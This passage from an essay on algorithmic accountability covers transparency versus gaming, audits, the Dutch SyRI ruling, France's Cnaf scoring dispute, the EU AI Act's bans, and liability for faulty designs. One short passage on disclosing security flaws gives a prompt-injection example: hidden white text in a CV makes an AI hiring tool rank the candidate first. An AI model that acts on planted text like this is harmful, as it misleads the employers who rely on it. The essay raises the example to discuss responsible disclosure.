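Sixty cheats who still live with their partners now leave a tap running to avoid being flagged. Another 30 people, who are honest and travel for work, now know why they look suspicious, so they send the agency proof of their travel in advance. Publishing the model's criteria has spared these 30 an investigation, but it has also made the model useless for catching the cheats.

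The example is partly real. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, mention that a forerunner of SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, used water consumption as a sign of benefit fraud. They think that when a system can be gamed, the cause is mostly poor proxies. Someone who tries to game a credit score by paying off an overdraft actually becomes a better borrower, and nobody can alter their own past record. This is a good argument against using water consumption as a proxy, but some useful predictors are also easy to fake.

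Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how much transparency weakened predictions in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and offered them up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for instance, having a high income. Revealing how the app classified people reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. The researchers had also paid people to change particular habits, and found that outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. A model that allowed for these differences reduced the loss from transparency to about 8%.

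That greatly reduces the loss from disclosure, but an agency would have to run such experiments first, and its model would fit ordinary behavior slightly worse. People might also try harder to manipulate the model for a benefit than for a small prize. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned how a program decided who was eligible. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

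Secrecy has costs too, because people who cannot see a rule will guess at it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as

price of opacity = error with a hidden rule − error with a published rule

where the decision-maker has designed both rules to withstand gaming. If the price is positive, publishing is the better policy. It can be positive because a rule that allows for well-informed people may misjudge people who are guessing.

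In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), people guess the current rule from past ones, giving each older rule γ times the weight of the one after it. In some worst cases, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or ten if γ is 0.9. However, the proof assumes that some rule would still sort everyone correctly after they adapted to it. No rule based on water use could do that if anyone can run a tap, so the theorem does not show that the agency should publish its rule.

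Governments sometimes overuse the argument that disclosure helps people game a system. Tech Monitor reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) redacted findings on how age, disability and nationality affected its fraud detection, arguing that fraudsters could use them. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities. But a claimant who learns that a model refers too many people of a certain age cannot change their age. The department has since published a fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, so it evidently could disclose more than it first did.

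An agency can show a trusted outsider, in confidence, the details of a model that would help evaders. The watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, the IMA (2026), visited the DWP, saw data there and was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. Fraudsters learned nothing from the visit, but the public has to take the watchdog's word for the finding. The model's mistakes could also still fall more heavily on foreigners, as those of Amsterdam's model did in its first test, although it did not use nationality either.

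### Readable models and accurate ones

Engineers sometimes resist transparency because the most accurate model may be too complicated for anyone to follow. With ordinary records, such as ages, diagnoses and incomes, a readable model is often only slightly less accurate. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues used a readable model, of the same family as Amsterdam's, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

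The readable model also let engineers see a dangerous pattern it had learned, that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors could explain this, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged the patients who most needed that treatment. Transparency helped the engineers in this case, since a less readable model could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

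The conflict is more serious for photographs, speech and free text, where readable models are seldom nearly as accurate as neural networks. Developers often train a second, simpler model to explain the neural network, but its explanations may be wrong. If the simple model matches the original in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets an explanation of a decision that the original did not make.

Companies can often choose among several true explanations of the same decision. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and the model would have approved it if the applicant had earned €200 more a month or had one fewer credit card. Both explanations are true, and the bank can choose which to give. Busuioc and colleagues therefore distinguish explanation, in which the company describes its own system, from disclosure, which lets outsiders examine the system. Most citizens could not make sense of the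 code, but journalists, researchers and lawyers could check it on their behalf.

### Security flaws and private records

Publishing a security flaw both warns a product's users and shows attackers how to exploit it. Say a researcher discovers that a line of white text hidden in a CV makes a hiring tool rank the candidate first. Security researchers usually report such a flaw privately and publish it after a deadline, typically 90 days at Google's Project Zero. Until then, employers keep relying on a tool they don't know is broken. The deadline also works best when a patch can fix the flaw permanently, but people who trick language models can often reword a blocked attack.

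Privacy law creates a different problem, because auditors need to know what happened to real people. European law requires any use of personal data to be necessary and proportionate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York City's hiring rules forbid auditors to infer a missing race or sex, even if the hiring tool itself makes such inferences. The ban protects applicants from wrong guesses about their race, but it also leaves people with missing data out of the audit's comparison.

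Cen and Alur recommend that auditors get at least "black-box" access, meaning they can feed a system cases of their choice and see the outputs. These cases can be invented, so the auditor needs no personal records and learns few trade secrets. But this kind of audit can easily miss harm from a system that is working as intended. For example, invented patients would not have exposed the harm from the health-care algorithm, because finding it required records of how sick real patients were.

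Reading how the developer trained the system can be a more useful way to find a bad objective. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A whistleblower made this public in 2021. An auditor with the formula could have asked about it much earlier, but Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably a company's most valuable secret.

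When records have to stay private, their holder can run tests for outsiders, as Amsterdam did for journalists. The outsiders then depend on the holder's honesty and can test only for patterns they already suspect. Vetted researchers who work with the records in a secure room can explore more freely, though someone has to choose them and check what they take out. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) suggests putting genuine secrets in a confidential annex for regulators and publishing a meaningful summary. A company would then have a reason to call every embarrassing finding a secret, so a regulator would need to decide what goes in the annex.

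### The argument that repairs distract

These compromises all assume that the system is worth improving. In a 2018 essay, the legal scholar Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the effort to "solve" bias in AI a seductive diversion. They argued that it turns a social problem into a computational one, and that success can make matters worse, since face recognition that works equally well on everyone is a better surveillance tool. While experts compare error rates, fewer people ask whether anyone should build the system at all. Police use of face recognition in Britain grew as false alerts fell, which fits this argument.

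Narayanan argues that bias gets so much attention because it gives computer scientists a tidy mathematical problem and lawyers an established body of law to apply, and because companies find it much less threatening than demands for systemic reform. Amazon, for instance, scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women. Narayanan finds that organizations are much more reluctant to give people proper appeals, which are costly. The sociologist Mike Zajko argues in *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) that concern about biased algorithms should start from an understanding of how society keeps reproducing inequality.

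*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the argument through satire. Its narrators are researchers helping a company that grinds old people into food. The company's algorithm looks for people over 60 with few social ties, and drones collect them. The researchers audit the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, the three principles that then dominated research on AI ethics. They find that it selects white men far more often than anyone else. The company corrects this by collecting more data.

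| Group | Selected before the audit | Selected after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White men (not transgender) | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White women (not transgender) | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Black women (not transgender) | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| White transgender men | 2.2% | 44.2% |

The repair made the rates much more equal, but it did not spare any white men. For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object before it takes them. Relatives can appeal within 30 days, and if they win, the company offers them another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists every variable and score behind the decision.

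The satire shows that a system can pass these tests and still be monstrous. It cannot show how often real audits protect bad systems, and few auditors would claim that passing their tests is enough to justify killing people. It is also an easy case, because every reader already rejects the system's purpose. People disagree about fraud detection and pretrial detention, so critics of systems used for those purposes have to argue that they are wrong, which the satire takes for granted.

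One of its jokes even supports disclosure. A woman learns that the algorithm has selected her, which she would not have known without the company's new transparency. She asks whether the newspapers know and says that somebody should investigate. But the company's executives are delighted with the publicity, which they see as free advertising.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel that satirizes a newer remedy, pluralistic alignment, which trains AI models to reflect the values of different communities. The company now lets each community choose whom to grind up, then measures how closely the model follows that choice. It throws out complaints as outliers and awards itself a safety badge. The satire criticizes the habit of treating the choice of values as a technical problem, when the people the drones collect may have had no say in that choice. According to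 a note, it does not condemn all alignment work.

### Do explanations and audits win undeserved trust?

If disclosure made people accept systems regardless of merit, it would protect bad ones. There is some evidence for this. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, and 93% agreed if they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies". A real reason did no better. But for 20 pages, the empty reason had no effect, which suggests that people pay more attention when a request is a bigger inconvenience.

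Experiments with software have produced similar results. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues found that people trusted an app's nutrition advice about as much when its explanations were empty as when they were real. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested a model that used race and sex to recommend who should get bail. People with legal training were far more willing to trust it when the explanation left out those traits and cited more acceptable ones correlated with them. The misleading explanation still predicted the model's decisions well, so checking only its accuracy would not have exposed it.

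But more information can also reduce trust. René Kizilcec found in 2016 that students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted a grading algorithm more if they were told how it worked, but their trust fell again when they also saw the raw marks that went into the grade. This fits Busuioc and colleagues' distinction, since a company's account may reassure people more than the underlying data would.

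Companies expect audits to reassure customers, which is why sellers of hiring software advertise them. In January 2021 the vendor HireVue publicized a favorable outside audit that had examined only one type of its assessments. It also announced that it had stopped analyzing candidates' faces, a practice campaigners had attacked. The audit helped its marketing but evidently did not end the pressure to change its product.

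Politicians can value openness for similar reasons. The chair of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, discussing the DWP's model, told Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that departments must be transparent "to secure public confidence in these AI tools". That is a good reason for disclosure if the tools deserve confidence, but openness should reduce confidence in tools that don't.

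### How opponents used disclosure in France

A French dispute shows how disclosure can help people who want to abolish a system. The national family benefits fund, Cnaf, scores about 13 million households a month to help choose which ones to check. In January 2026 it published the code of its new model online, including every variable and its weight (*Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF*, 2026). The model estimates which households are most likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. It uses logistic regression, which is readable because a one-unit increase in a variable with weight w multiplies the odds of such an overpayment by e^w.

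Gaming should be a smaller problem here than with the water meters. According to Cnaf's *Note explicative datamining*, the checks look for mistakes in people's declarations, not deliberate fraud, except in cases chosen by a special anti-fraud unit. Someone who has made an honest mistake has no reason to disguise it. Many of the variables, such as having a child over 19 at home or the amount of benefits received, are also hard to fake without much effort or expense.

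By then 25 organizations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, were asking France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net welcomed the publication but warned that transparency alone was not enough and should not distract from the discrimination. The coalition then used the code in court, arguing in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* that a weight raising the score of people with a legally protected trait is direct discrimination because it exposes them to more checks.

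The coalition's other evidence was an internal study of who received high scores, which Cnaf had given to an ethics committee it had set up. Some of the organizations suing Cnaf had seats on that committee, so they obtained the study legally. By the coalition's account, the study showed that single parents, and single mothers in particular, were overrepresented in the top 5% of scores under both the old and the new model. Cnaf disputed that the study was reliable enough to prove discrimination. It also told the court that the model, because of how it is built, tends to target low-income households more than better-off ones.

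Even in this case, disclosure was incomplete. Five days after publishing the new code, Cnaf was still defending secrecy in court, the coalition complained, and had not yet released the old model. But other critics of the system were also making specific objections. The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, called the justification for such differences in treatment approximate and the evaluation of their effects deficient in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026). An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, listed traits that raise a household's score and proposed to ban targeting people by family situation, income or benefits.

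Busuioc and colleagues have this kind of use in mind when they defend transparency as a first step in holding power to account. In their view, if nobody acts on what a government discloses, weak courts, parliaments or regulators are at fault and should be strengthened. That is mostly convincing, but a government that knows its regulators are weak may disclose a great deal because it expects no consequences.

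### When a repair delays reform

Narayanan accepts that nobody has shown that partial repairs delay deeper reform, and says the claim is hard to test. Researchers would need to know what would have happened without the repair. They could compare cities that adopted bias audits with similar cities that did not, but cities with active campaigners are probably more likely to get both audits and reforms.

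People whom a system is harming now may reasonably prefer a partial repair to a long wait. Suppose reform would end a harm in T₀ years without a repair and in T₁ years with one. If the repair removes a share r of the yearly harm but makes the system g times as widely used, it reduces the total harm as long as

(1 − r) × g × T₁ < T₀

A repair that halves the harm per use without increasing use is therefore worthwhile unless it more than doubles the wait. If use also doubles, the repair gains nothing even if it causes no delay. For someone who objects to being scanned by the police at all, better accuracy removes none of the harm, so r is zero and any growth in scanning is a loss.

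Nobody knows these numbers in advance, and the formula adds up harms to different people. A sick patient who gets a nurse this year benefits even if others wait longer for a better health system. Some campaigners for fair algorithms have similarly argued that marginalized people have already waited too long for public opinion to change. Narayanan thinks redistribution without public support is a bad strategy, whatever its moral merits, because people will fiercely resist it when they notice it.

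Repairs probably delay reform most when they remove the complaint that gets the most attention and produce little except a certificate. In New York, for example, an employer can take reassurance from the impact ratios of a hiring tool that does not work. A repair is more likely to help reformers when it requires someone to measure what happens to people and opponents can get the results. Amsterdam ran a live pilot to try to rescue a model, and the results gave the city the evidence to stop.

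Audits could provide more of this evidence if they compared using a system with not using it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. In France, the obvious alternative is to choose households for checks at random. The notes of Cnaf's own ethics working group (Cnaf, 2025) record a warning that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid, because the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to give up such targeting.

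Cnaf could choose some of its checks at random and compare the results with those of the checks its model selects. Random selection would almost certainly find fewer overpayments per check, but the comparison would show how many more the model finds and how many extra checks poor families undergo as a result. Cnaf could also publish exactly how the random selection works, because nobody can game it.

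## Bans, licences and the burden of proof

The organizations suing Cnaf want a court to stop the scoring of French families altogether. Neither a better model nor fuller disclosure would do that. Several remedies can address a system's purpose. A court can strike the system down, a legislature can ban it or require a justification before it is used, the people it affects can sometimes refuse it, and a jury can make its maker pay damages. Supporters of these remedies often complain that audits and notices change little, so the remedies should also be judged by whether they change anyone's benefits, job, home or liberty.

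### How SyRI lost in court

Dutch public bodies used SyRI to pool their records and look for people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing and debts. One agency replaced names with codes and linked the files. A risk model then gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and produced a potential hit when the total passed a cut-off. Government analysts reviewed the hits and decided whom to report for investigation. In Rotterdam the system picked out 1,263 suspicious addresses, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*, and nobody had to tell the residents.

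Several civil liberties groups sued, and FNV, a trade union federation, joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state intrude on private life only when "necessary in a democratic society". Judges applying that test ask whether the state has a legitimate aim and a pressing need, and then whether the intrusion is proportionate to what it achieves.

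The state won on the first two points (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The claimants accepted that fighting fraud is legitimate, but argued that SyRI was too severe a tool and had caught little fraud. The judges cited the state's uncontested estimate of at least €500 million in welfare fraud, and held that the state did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

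The claimants against SyRI won mainly because of its secrecy. The law did not reveal which facts counted as signs of risk, how the model used them or how it had been validated. The state said its inspectors had verified the signs, but the judges could not check this. Officials had used SyRI only in "problem" districts. The judges did not consider that unlawful in every case, but they saw a risk of bias against poor or migrant residents, because SyRI could process so much data and relied on risk profiles. They could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. People could also hardly defend themselves against a report they did not know about. A related objection was that each agency decided for itself whether its data were needed, and no independent body reviewed a whole project in advance.

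Transparency had more effect in The Hague than in New York, where an employer can publish a bad audit and keep using the tool. The Dutch state's failure to explain SyRI counted against it in court, and it had to stop using the system. The challengers did not have to show that SyRI was biased or useless, which they could not have done without seeing it.

But a government can also use a ruling about secrecy to work out how to repair the law. The judges found the law unlawful "in its current form" and wrote that other safeguards might have made up for the lack of transparency. They did not order the state to reveal its risk models, and they left in place a separate section that lets agencies share data to fight fraud.

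American judges also find it easier to review an agency's openness than its purpose. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that courts came to rely on records, stated reasons and disclosure partly because they could not follow the technical substance. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools for quality, fairness and accuracy. That would reward careful testing, but it would also have favored a city like Amsterdam, where claimants objected to something the tests did not cover.

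### The neighborhoods after the ruling

SyRI ended, but much of the profiling continued. When journalists asked the city of Utrecht for documents, they found that local and national agencies were still combining data on residents of Overvecht, a low-income neighborhood. The same had happened in dozens of other neighborhoods, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*. Having a baby as a single mother on welfare counted as a sign of risk. In Zaandam, a mother of three said that investigators had gone through her family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

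According to Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust*, the government later announced that it would halt all neighborhood projects for detecting benefit fraud. The announcement followed months of reporting, so freedom-of-information requests probably contributed as much to the decision as the judgment did. Some officials had known that the projects' legal basis was weak. In Venlo, where one project targeted migrant workers, internal documents described ignoring privacy laws as a "political decision".

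Since March 2025 a new law has set conditions for data sharing within four partnerships, mainly against organized crime and money laundering (Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024)). Computable reports that people receive a notification when the partners exchange their data. This partly answers the judges' complaint about SyRI, but it does not satisfy people who object to the pooling itself. Opponents of the law included FNV and the National Client Council, which represents benefit recipients and was also a party to the SyRI case.

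### What the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans companies and public bodies from certain practices, however accurate or well documented the system is, instead of leaving the balance to a judge. Lewis Silkin's *Prohibited practices and AI literacy requirements of EU AI Act now applicable* (2025) explains that eight bans have applied since February 2025. Lawmakers have since added two on sexual images, and nearly all the bans have limits.

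| Banned practice | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Social scoring | Only if it leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the forecast relies solely on profiling or personality |
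| Building face databases from the internet or security cameras | Only if the collection is untargeted |
| Reading emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are exempt |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data | Some sorting of lawfully acquired data is exempt |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Allowed for some searches, such as for missing people or suspects in serious crimes |
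| Sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | General-purpose tools are exempt if their safeguards are adequate |

The Act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

London's police could not use their present watchlists in an EU country bound by the ban, because the lists include people wanted for theft. Better software would not change that. But a pretrial tool that scores defendants on their criminal records would probably fall outside the ban on predicting crime, and the Act lists such tools as high-risk instead.

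Under the newest bans, whether a product is legal can depend on how it is engineered. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) notes that the ban on manipulation did not cover sexual deepfakes, because the software does not manipulate the victim into doing anything. The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and a tool built to undress people in photographs is now illegal. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the legality of a general image generator depends on whether such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whether the provider has adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them. A regulator would therefore have to test the safeguards to find out whether the product is banned.

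There is little evidence yet of what the bans have achieved. Authorities could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, and in May some countries were still choosing which authorities would do so. Denmark's digital agency reported in September that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, including in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Some companies may have quietly withdrawn products to comply with the law, but nobody seems to have counted them.

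Older laws have sometimes worked sooner than AI-specific ones. In May 2026 Italy's data protection authority warned Myndoor, a startup whose plug-in estimates employees' stress from their Slack and Microsoft Teams messages. The warning cited both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation and carried no fine, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026). The AI Act's ban on reading emotions at work leaves out written messages, but data protection law covers them.

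The Commission's May report also places the burden of proof on those who want a ban. Several respondents to its consultation wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it had no evidence that the Act's high-risk rules would fail to protect people. But those rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody could have produced that evidence. For self-help chatbots, the Commission suggested that the duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI might reduce some of the risks, but research on such reminders gives this little support.

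### American cities that banned face recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. A city that bans the technology does not need to decide which error rate is acceptable or how many people may be on a watchlist.

Some officers got around the bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had requested at least five such searches since the ban, none of which produced a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13. These are serious breaches of trust, but the numbers are tiny for big-city forces over several years. Even if the true figures were ten times higher, the bans would have prevented most of the searches these forces would otherwise have made.

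New Orleans is a worse case. The city banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with violent crime rising, the council allowed it for investigating violent crimes but not for general surveillance. But from early 2023, a private nonprofit called Project NOLA scanned faces with more than 200 cameras and sent live alerts to officers' phones. The *Washington Post* found in 2025 that police had made dozens of arrests with this help and left them out of the reports they were required to give the council. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

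Banning a police department from operating a system does little if a private group can run it and pass the matches to police. Better drafting could close that gap by forbidding police to receive or act on the matches. Someone would still have to find out when police broke that rule, and in all three cities it was journalists who discovered what police were doing.

### Unlawful until justified

When lawmakers ban a practice, they decide in advance that it is wrong. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would instead put the burden of proof on developers. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), they propose "unlawfulness by default", under which a high-risk system would be illegal until its developer had shown that it was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purpose was legitimate. The presumption against predictive optimization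 works in much the same way, but it is an argument in a paper and has no legal force.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose companies propose 100 systems, 60 that would be useful and 40 that would be harmful, and the evidence is clear for only half of each group.

| | Useful systems in use | Harmful systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful until someone proves harm | 60 | 20 |
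| Unlawful until the developer justifies it | 30 | 0 |

The stricter rule prevents 20 harmful systems and loses 30 useful ones. If each useful system does an amount of good *b* and each harmful one an amount of harm *h*, the stricter rule is better when

20h > 30b

that is, when the average harmful system does more than one and a half times as much damage as the average useful one does good. For systems that can put someone in jail or take away their income, that is easy to believe. It is much harder to believe for software that recommends films.

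The EU's nearest equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. Public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score borrowers, must write it before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what could go wrong and what they will do about it. They then notify a regulator but need not wait for permission. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act encourages participation by affected groups only "where appropriate", and that some existing frameworks require documents without making clear who may challenge a system's purpose. The postponement of the high-risk rules also delays this duty.

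An official who wants a fraud-detection model could therefore complete the assessment honestly, list wrongful investigations among the risks, promise staff training and go ahead. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, the official would first have to persuade somebody else that the purpose was legitimate.

No country has put the burden of proof on AI developers on a large scale, but drug makers have carried it for decades. In 1962 the US Congress began requiring them to prove that their products worked, and applied the rule to thousands already on sale. By 1984 reviewers had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, without anyone having to prove that those drugs were dangerous. A similar rule for hiring software would demand evidence of validity, which New York City does not require. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than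 half, but critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962.

The comparison with drug licensing works less well when people disagree about what an AI system should be used for. Patients, doctors and drug companies agree that a medicine should cure people, so a trial can settle whether it deserves a licence. A trial could show that a model finds fraud, but not whether a city should use it to look for fraud among its poorest households. A licensing board would have to use its own judgment to answer that question, and companies would have a strong incentive to influence who sat on the board.

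### Being asked and being able to refuse

People who live with a system could judge its purpose themselves. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein published a "ladder" of citizen participation, which placed consultation well below real power. Officials can consult people and then ignore their answer without consequence. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop, but the city was free to continue.

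In 2018 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn planned to replace key fobs with face recognition at the entrances. Because the apartments were rent-stabilized, the landlord needed approval from a state housing agency, and tenants had a right to object. More than 130 did so in 2019, with help from legal aid lawyers. Some complained that the building already had plenty of cameras. The landlord dropped the plan that November, before the agency had ruled, and the tenants still enter without a face scan.

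The tenants could not veto the system on their own, but they learned of it before it was installed and could take their objection to someone with the authority to reject it. Bad publicity also helped, though other tenants may not be able to count on it.

German employees have a firmer right, because an employer there cannot introduce technology that monitors staff behavior or performance unless the elected works council agrees or an arbitration board overrules the council. How far this right extends depends on what counts as monitoring. In January 2024 a labor court in Hamburg held that a works council could not block the use of ChatGPT through employees' own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did there.

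A power to refuse can also protect people who benefit from an unfair system. Correcting the American health-care algorithm would have moved hundreds of places from white patients to sicker Black ones. If every affected group had held a veto, the patients about to lose their places could have blocked the correction. It is also not always clear who may speak for a group. The National Client Council represents people on benefits, but the judges in the SyRI case ruled its claim inadmissible, so the case went ahead without it.

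### Suing over a design that works

Product liability law distinguishes a faulty item from a faulty design. A ladder that leaves the factory with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect. If every ladder matches the drawings but tips over too easily, the design may be defective, and the maker cannot defend it by showing that the ladders met their specification. A maker can therefore be liable for harm from a product that works as designed.

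Courts often ask whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. The American judge Learned Hand put the test for negligence into a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose that adding a stopping point to an endless feed would cost a company $3 million a year in advertising. A million teenagers use the feed, and the stopping point would spare one in 10,000 of them a serious illness that does $50,000 of harm. It would prevent 100 illnesses and $5 million of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. The feed works exactly as its designers intended in either case.

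In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles applied this kind of reasoning to social media. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed features such as endless scrolling and autoplay for her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

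The verdict depended on separating design from content, because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judges disagree on how to separate the two. In 2023 a federal judge handling similar cases ruled that Section 230 blocked claims that endless feeds were a design defect, but let claims about weak parental controls and missing warnings go ahead. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its maker would find it harder to rely on Section 230.

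Meta's share of the award was $4.2 million, which it earns in about 11 minutes. The verdict matters more for the thousands of similar claims behind it, since a company that expects to lose many of them has a reason to change its product. The company could instead pay, or add a warning and argue that users knew the risk.

Liability also requires an injured person who can show what caused the injury. Meta blamed K.G.M.'s difficult home life, and the jurors had to decide whether the apps were a substantial factor as well. There are no medical records to bring to court when someone stays away from a protest because of police cameras, or when a society's institutions gradually stop depending on people.

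### What these remedies need, and what they cost

None of these remedies makes disclosure unnecessary, and most of them need some testing as well.

| Remedy | What has to come to light | What someone has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Court review | How the system works, or the state's refusal to explain it | Little, if secrecy decides the case |
| Ban | That someone is using the banned practice | Sometimes nothing, sometimes whether safeguards work |
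| Prior justification | The purpose and the developer's evidence | Accuracy, bias and validity |
| Power to refuse | The plan, before the system is in use | Nothing, though results would inform the choice |
| Design liability | Internal documents about what the company knew | Whether the design caused harm and another would have caused less |

The difference from an ordinary transparency rule is that somebody can stop the system, or make it expensive, once the facts are out.

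Stopping an AI system has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, because nobody can interview the people it would have helped. A ban on live face recognition in London, for example, would leave some dangerous people free. A licensing rule that kept out a useless hiring tool might also keep out a good one from a small company, since large companies can more easily afford the studies needed for a licence.

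Whoever is in office also decides which purposes are acceptable. New Orleans's council changed its mind within two years, and EU governments exempted their own national security work. Elected politicians have a better claim to make these choices than engineers or vendors, but the people most closely watched by welfare and policing systems often have the least political influence.

A rule about AI usually does not cover human decisions. A caseworker who suspects single mothers by instinct does not break the AI Act. When Amsterdam gave up its model, it returned to caseworkers who had their own biases, and no law required the city to justify them. Lawmakers could avoid this by regulating the intrusion instead of the tool. For example, a rule that investigators need specific evidence against a person before visiting her home unannounced would protect her whether the suspicion came from a model,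 a caseworker or a neighbor.
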